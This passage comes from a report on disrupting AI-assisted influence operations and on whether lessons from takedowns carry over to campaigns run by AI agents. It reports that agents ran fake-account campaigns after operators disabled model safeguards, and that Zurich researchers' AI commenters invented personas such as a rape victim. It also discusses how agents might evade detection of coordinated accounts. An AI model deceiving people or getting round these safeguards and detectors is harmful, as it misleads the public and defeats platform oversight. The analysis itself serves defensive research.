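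This was a plan, and OpenAI did not show that the operators had carried it out on Facebook. If they had, a takedown would have removed the accounts Facebook found, and they could have continued with the others. The model ban ended their access to ChatGPT's help with editing and programming after they had received much of it. They had asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage activity on several platforms, and any code it supplied would have kept working after the ban.

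In the related Tech and Tariffs campaign, accounts quoted the same unrelated post, and X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI has not said whether the operators of either campaign returned.

The Burke Institute posts that OpenAI could stop advertised a website whose articles came from elsewhere. One of the operators had also used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, which could keep using them. About a week after OpenAI's report, the institute was still defending itself publicly, with an angry statement that disputed Le Monde's coverage but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

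Dark Clark received the highest rating OpenAI had given, although AI played a minor role in it. According to Bot Mutiny, its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. The forged documents and audio scripts were an exception, and some of those stories spread widely. Local employees wrote much of what the research centre published, apparently in good faith.

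The reports alone would be weak evidence of success, but the fact-checks and official denials suggest that some of the stories reached the public. The ban on ChatGPT deprived the operators of help with their paperwork and some of their forgeries, but they still had a working organisation. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs of a link between the operators and a group described as a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. If that is right, people in this line of work were active long before chatbots and could manage without them.

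The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen real publications. The operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch the articles, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, the month OpenAI announced its ban, and only the publications can withdraw them.

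The same operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. One of the publications that accepted their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Persuading a few editors therefore gave them access to larger audiences than producing many comments did. OpenAI said that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

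### Whether bans impose real costs

The main argument for banning influence operators from AI models is what investigators learn in the process. From operators' prompts, they have learned about staffing, plans for surviving takedowns and disappointing results. A few AI-generated posts led OpenAI to the Burke Institute and then Meta to the institute's accounts. Operators also lose time when they have to open new accounts, find another model or rewrite their software, though nobody has measured how much.

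The case against bans is that text and images are among the easiest things for an operation to replace. Stop News returned, the operator behind A2Z had a second supplier, and the Takaichi campaign needed no help from ChatGPT. OpenAI's repeated finding that operators use AI to speed up existing work supports this view, because an operation that gained less from ChatGPT loses less when OpenAI closes its accounts.

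Both arguments can be right, since a ban may hinder the operator little while giving investigators a great deal of information. The evidence that bans help investigators is stronger. Investigators have acted on information from these cases, but no one has shown that an operation became smaller or more expensive because it lost access to a model.

The two benefits can also conflict. Investigators learn from prompts only while operators keep using a model that someone monitors. Each ban gives operators a reason to move to open-weight models, and each published report shows them how they were detected. Some scammers have already asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. An AI company could delay banning an operation to learn more, as may have happened with the police-linked user, who returned with the status report two weeks after the refusal. But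 the company would be providing a service to the operation in the meantime.

Researchers could better test how much losing a model disrupts an operation by following one whose social media accounts stay online afterward. Nine—emdash Line made this possible for a time. Researchers could have compared how often its X accounts posted, how much text they repeated and how many language mistakes they made before and after the ban. If none of these had changed, it would probably have meant that the operators had easily found a substitute.

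## Which findings carry over to AI agents

In almost every operation with a documented takedown, people decided what to post and how to rebuild. This includes AI-assisted operations, in which people direct the accounts and use AI for tasks such as writing or translation. In an AI-run operation, people set only the goals, and AI agents decide what to post, whom to answer and how to rebuild. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can operate software and carry out many steps without further instructions. Past takedowns are a good guide to AI-run operations only where people and agents face the same limits.

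### The first reports of AI-run campaigns

In an August 2026 report that dealt mainly with the first half of the year, Meta said it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale by threat actors", referring to AI agents. The threat actors included scammers and hackers as well as influence operators. Meta thought that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented its adversaries from automating everything, but it did not expect defenders to keep their advantage indefinitely.

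A month later, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described campaigns that were much closer to AI-run operations. Iran, China and groups in Israel had used Chinese open-weight models to create hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials, who spoke anonymously, said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating a fake account.

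The two accounts could both be true. Hundreds of agents may not count as extensive use, and some of the campaigns may have begun after the period Meta covered. Many operators also still use older methods. The two operations that OpenAI exposed in October relied on a staffed research centre and on invented journalists who pitched articles to editors.

Frenkel and colleagues call the agent campaigns crude, but Spamouflage was also crude and kept returning for four years. The agent campaigns are too recent to have a comparable history of takedowns and returns, so the best available test is to identify which parts of rebuilding a network an agent makes easier.

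### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will remove the limits that earlier operations faced. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for Africa.

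Schroeder and colleagues' main example of the limits of human-run influence operations is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think such operations suffered because people are expensive, work slowly and can test only a few ideas. AI agents could post around the clock, look for receptive communities and run huge numbers of small experiments. They could also make it seem that many independent people agree, which matters because people often judge an opinion by how many others appear to hold it.

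The agency's record also supports a less alarming conclusion, that producing more content may add little influence. Its team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, so it was not obviously short of material. If its Twitter posts changed few minds because most readers were already convinced, more posts would not have helped much. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

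Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms they describe to depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. Most of what they say about swarms is a forecast, and evidence from takedowns can test only part of it.

### Obtaining accounts

Human operators had to register or buy accounts, then log in and maintain them. Verifying an account costs about ten cents on several large platforms, so the labour probably cost more than the account. Agents can do this work, as they did in the campaigns that used Chinese models, and can try another supplier as soon as one fails.

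AI agents still need phone numbers and internet connections from the same suppliers as everyone else, so a platform that rejects numbers from a particular provider stops both agents and people. Agents also have to wait for accounts to age, but they can use that time better. Meta noticed the 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan partly because their names were gibberish. An agent could choose sensible names and give each account some ordinary activity, so believable old accounts may become cheaper.

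The earlier finding that account prices do little to limit how many accounts return also holds for agents, probably more strongly, because human labour was part of the cost of replacing accounts and agents need less of it. The replacement rate would then depend mainly on how well a platform checks new registrations, which varied widely in the NATO centre's experiment.

### Building personas and audiences

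Spamouflage's operators spent about a year building contacts for He Jingrun, one of their few personas to reach real people. AI agents could maintain thousands of such personas at once, remembering what each had said and to whom. The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from two AI-assisted projects, a Russian website and an experiment on Reddit.

DCWeekly.org was a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news site. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, almost word for word. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a particular slant, and also used AI to score possible source articles for importance. Researchers know this because some of the model's notes were left in the published text, including one that described the article's tone as critical of US support for the war in Ukraine.

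*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers used the busier part as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. Articles also covered a wider range of topics, with a measure of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and respondents found the site no less credible.

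The older articles were copied from experienced partisan writers, so the AI matched a fairly high standard. But the operators also added Fox News and more Russian state media as sources at the same time, which could explain some of the wider coverage. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed too.

The AI-written articles seem to have served mostly to make the site look real. Its most successful story was the operation's invented claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. After the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, several similar ones appeared within months. AI made it easier to fill them with articles, but text was already easy to replace. Doppelganger's operators had replacements for seized sites within a day by reusing old articles.

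The Reddit experiment tested whether AI could change people's views in conversation. University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI to comment in r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' own summary, covers comments on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best in a knockout contest. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, so a person still made the final decision.

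| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details about the poster | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

Another model had guessed the personal details, such as age and political views, from the poster's history, but these details made almost no difference. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) also reports that no forum user suggested the comments might come from AI.

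The gap between AI and people is large, but several things make it hard to interpret. The researchers dropped more than half the posts because they had since been deleted. They did not assign any posts at random to human writers, so the AI and human replies may have faced different audiences. Users of this forum have also asked others to change their minds, unlike most people reading about politics. And the AI invented life experiences to suit its arguments, which honest commenters can't do. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, report that it posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, among others.

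Reddit's response is more relevant to takedowns. The researchers started with 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks (Ho 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). A shadow-banned account can still view the forum, but nobody else sees its posts. The other 13 kept posting, together making about 10 to 15 comments a day, and were still active when the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment until it was over. It then banned all the accounts, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

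Reddit therefore caught 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) in two weeks without knowing what they were for. That is almost 7% of the remaining accounts a day. At that rate, Reddit would probably have caught the other 13 within another three months, but they survived. They must have differed from the rest in some way that affected detection, and Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* calls their survival an unanswered question. They may have lasted because each posted only about once a day. An operation that found out what protected them could design all its accounts the same way.

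After past takedowns, operators replaced their accounts much faster than they regained readers. Agents will probably narrow this gap because they have plenty of time to win readers by replying to strangers. They are unlikely to close it, because new accounts still start without followers and real people can follow and read only a limited number of accounts.

Some operations may not need human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of domains that few people visit. The articles seem to be meant for programs that collect text for training AI models. Removing social media accounts would do little to disrupt an operation like that.

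### Hiding links between accounts

Detecting coordinated accounts usually depends on finding behaviour too similar to be coincidence. People who run many accounts have to keep each one's wording, schedule, device and internet connection separate, and they get careless. Spamouflage's operators, for example, posted the same "personal" comment from hundreds of accounts. Agents can write a new comment each time and vary when they post, and Schroeder and colleagues expect them to avoid much of the similarity that older detectors flag.

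A simulation suggests that agents working together still resemble one another. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 language-model agents. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom were sympathetic to the campaign. The ten got no instructions on how to coordinate. In one version they knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held regular planning discussions.

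| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts (1 is the maximum) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | not applicable |

Knowing who their teammates were was enough to produce most of the agents' coordination. They hardly needed a central account giving orders, so investigators who look for one may not find it. But even when the campaign agents did not know about each other, their posts were far more alike than those of ordinary users. The ordinary users were also language models, so the similarity probably came from the shared task rather than from machine writing in general.

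The simulation is an easy case for a detector because the agents were not told to hide and no platform was removing them. Agents told to avoid notice might disagree with one another in public or ignore their teammates' posts, but they would lose some of the mutual support that helped them spread the hashtag. The simulated ordinary users also had no shared cause. Real campaigners repeat slogans and share each other's posts, so a platform using these measures would sometimes remove genuine activists. Orlando and colleagues also ran each version of the simulation only three times.

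Operators also have to hide technical links between accounts. In its August report, Meta described an Iranian network that targeted African countries and used proxy connections and clean devices to reduce such links. Meta found it anyway, and it considers technical and behavioural signals "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". Agents need computers and internet connections, and a large network has to share some of them or pay for many. The earlier finding that shared control leaves traces therefore still holds, but the traces will less often be identical sentences.

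### Learning from removals

Human operators were often slow to learn. News Front returned to Facebook with addresses almost identical to the blocked ones, and Doppelganger's staff had to submit adverts repeatedly to learn what the filters caught. AI agents, by contrast, can examine results continuously. Meta expects scale and speed of adaptation to matter more than content quality in the next phase.

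The planning discussions in the simulation show what such learning might look like. Every five rounds, the agents reviewed how their recent posts had done. Each suggested three changes, and a separate agent combined the suggestions into a list of five. They settled on familiar tactics, such as boosting successful posts and agreeing on key phrases. With these discussions, ordinary users re-shared each campaign post 1.19 times on average, compared with 1.02 when the agents knew their goal and teammates but held no discussions, and 0.75 when they knew only their goal. Ordinary users did not comment more often, and the audience did not become more diverse.

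Those agents were learning what people liked, and every post gave them new information. Removals are harder to learn from because each account can be removed only once, sometimes long after whatever exposed it, and the platform may not explain its decision. An agent can compare removed accounts with surviving ones only if some survive, so the case for removing a whole network at once is stronger against agents than it was against people.

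A network that learns to be popular may also become easier to find, since the agents that planned together wrote the most similar posts and had the greatest overlap in what they re-shared. An operator would have to decide how much reach to give up to lower the risk of detection.

Operators' past tendency to repeat their mistakes is a poor guide to how agents will behave. An agent that keeps a record of failed addresses has no reason to try nearly the same ones again, and it can immediately share what it learned with every other account in the operation.

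### Funding and direction

An AI-run operation might need a few people where the Internet Research Agency needed hundreds. Groups that could never have afforded a large staff could then run influence operations, and established operators could survive large budget cuts. The agency seems to have closed because it lost its patron, and a cheaper operation might have found another patron or funded itself.

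The finding that demand keeps influence operations alive also applies to those run by AI agents. Doppelganger kept returning because its client kept paying for the work, and an operation run by agents still needs somebody to choose its goal and pay for computers, phone numbers and internet connections. However, less demand can be enough to sustain it.

Fewer employees also means fewer leaks. Much of what is known about the Social Design Agency comes from its leaked internal files, and the writers hired in Ghana could later describe who had employed them. An operation that runs agents on an open-weight model may have few such witnesses and no AI company reading its prompts. Investigators would lose some of their best evidence about what operators want and whether they think they are succeeding.

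Contractors paid for volume have the most obvious reason to adopt agents, because they could report far more posts and accounts at little extra cost. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, has already used free AI tools to make more material, and it also seeks publicity for its fakes. It emails hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations to ask whether the fakes are real, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. For a campaign like this, an article debunking a fake is another way to reach readers. A takedown might reduce the number of posts without affecting the campaign's efforts to get this coverage.

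### The replacement model with agents

The earlier model of replacement and removal used invented numbers, but it can show which of these changes would matter most. In that model, the live audience was r·g/d², where r is the number of new accounts a day, g is the number of followers each account gains a day, and d is the daily removal rate. Agents might raise r by opening accounts faster, raise g by conversing better, and lower d by hiding the links between accounts.

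| Change | r | d | g | Live accounts | Live audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 0.05 | 2 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Twice as many new accounts | 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 2,000 | 80,000 |
| Followers gained twice as fast | 50 | 0.05 | 4 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Removal rate halved | 50 | 0.025 | 2 | 2,000 | 160,000 |
| All three changes | 100 | 0.025 | 4 | 4,000 | 640,000 |

Avoiding removal matters most. Because d is squared, halving it quadruples the audience, while doubling r or g only doubles it.

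That advantage takes time to appear. For the first three weeks after the change, doubling g would increase the audience most. By thirty days, halving the removal rate would have raised the audience to about 75,000, compared with 71,000 from doubling g and 58,000 from doubling r. An operation with an election next month would therefore gain about as much from more engaging accounts as from better-hidden ones, while an operation that plans to stay for years would gain much more from better-hidden ones.

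The audience shrinks with the square of the removal rate, which also helps the platform. If agents open accounts twice as fast and each account gains followers twice as fast, the platform can bring the audience back to 40,000 by doubling its removal rate to 10% a day. If they open ten times as many accounts and each gains followers twice as fast, the platform would have to remove about 22% a day. That is hard, but it means raising the removal rate about 4.5 times to offset a twentyfold increase in audience.

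Even on these assumptions, 640,000 is probably too high. The model counts someone who follows five of the accounts as five followers, and thousands of accounts aimed at the same community would compete for the same people. The three numbers also affect one another. An operation that opens accounts faster leaves more evidence that they belong together, which could raise d. But the Reddit experiment suggests that a minority of accounts may have a removal rate close to zero and collect followers for months while the platform catches the rest.

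### Countermeasures that last and those that weaken

Removing accounts quickly still helps when AI agents run them, because each account has less time to find readers. But platforms would need to look harder for the accounts that last. Catching the 13 Zurich accounts that stayed for months would have done more good than catching the first 21 even sooner.

Action against account suppliers also remains useful. Agents can't produce SIM cards, and an operation that replaces accounts faster has to buy more of them. Schroeder and colleagues recommend disrupting the market for fake engagement and influence services, and making it easier for platforms to confirm that a person is behind an account. They also warn that such verification has drawbacks, because millions of people have no identity documents, dissidents may need to stay anonymous, and criminals can hijack verified accounts.

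Joint action against an operation's accounts, phone numbers and hosting becomes more important with AI agents, because they can quickly replace any one of these. AI companies can help less if the operation uses an open-weight model. Schroeder and colleagues propose sharing evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profits and international bodies that would publish verified incident reports. It could restore some of the outside scrutiny lost when the Stanford Internet Observatory closed.

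Sanctions and arrests can still put pressure on the people who direct and fund an operation. Those people will probably be harder to identify in a small operation, and arresting a junior employee will achieve even less if agents do the junior work.

Matching repeated text will become much less useful. Comparing the meaning of posts may still work, as the simulation suggests, but it carries a greater risk of flagging people who simply agree with each other. Investigators will also have fewer human mistakes to rely on, such as headlines in the wrong language or a comment posted with its serial number. Agents make mistakes too, such as the GPT-3 notes left in DCWeekly's articles, but an operator can use another model to check for those.

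AI also speeds up detection. Meta used automated systems built on language models against a terrorist organisation that was trying to return to its platforms, and removed about 9,000 assets. Meta says software that interprets images helps its investigators find prohibited material about ten times faster. If such systems can review new accounts as quickly as agents open them, faster replacement of removed accounts need not overwhelm a platform's staff.

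Influence operations are harder to detect than terrorist propaganda. Such propaganda breaks the rules whoever posts it, but a complaint about electricity prices is acceptable from a real customer, so detection depends on working out who controls the account. Platforms have an advantage here because they can see logins and devices across all their users, while agents see only their own accounts and what is public. But even a low error rate would affect many innocent people. A system that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 100 million genuine accounts would flag 100,000. Schroeder and colleagues point out that real grassroots campaigns often come in sudden bursts, and that operators could train agents to imitate these campaigns.

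Detection also helps only if the platform acts on it. Reader Supported News reported that Bluesky suspended 65% of Operation Overload's fake accounts, while researchers said X had taken "minimal action" despite numerous reports. X could have acted on those reports without better AI detection. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that one reason a platform might hesitate is that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in its revenue.
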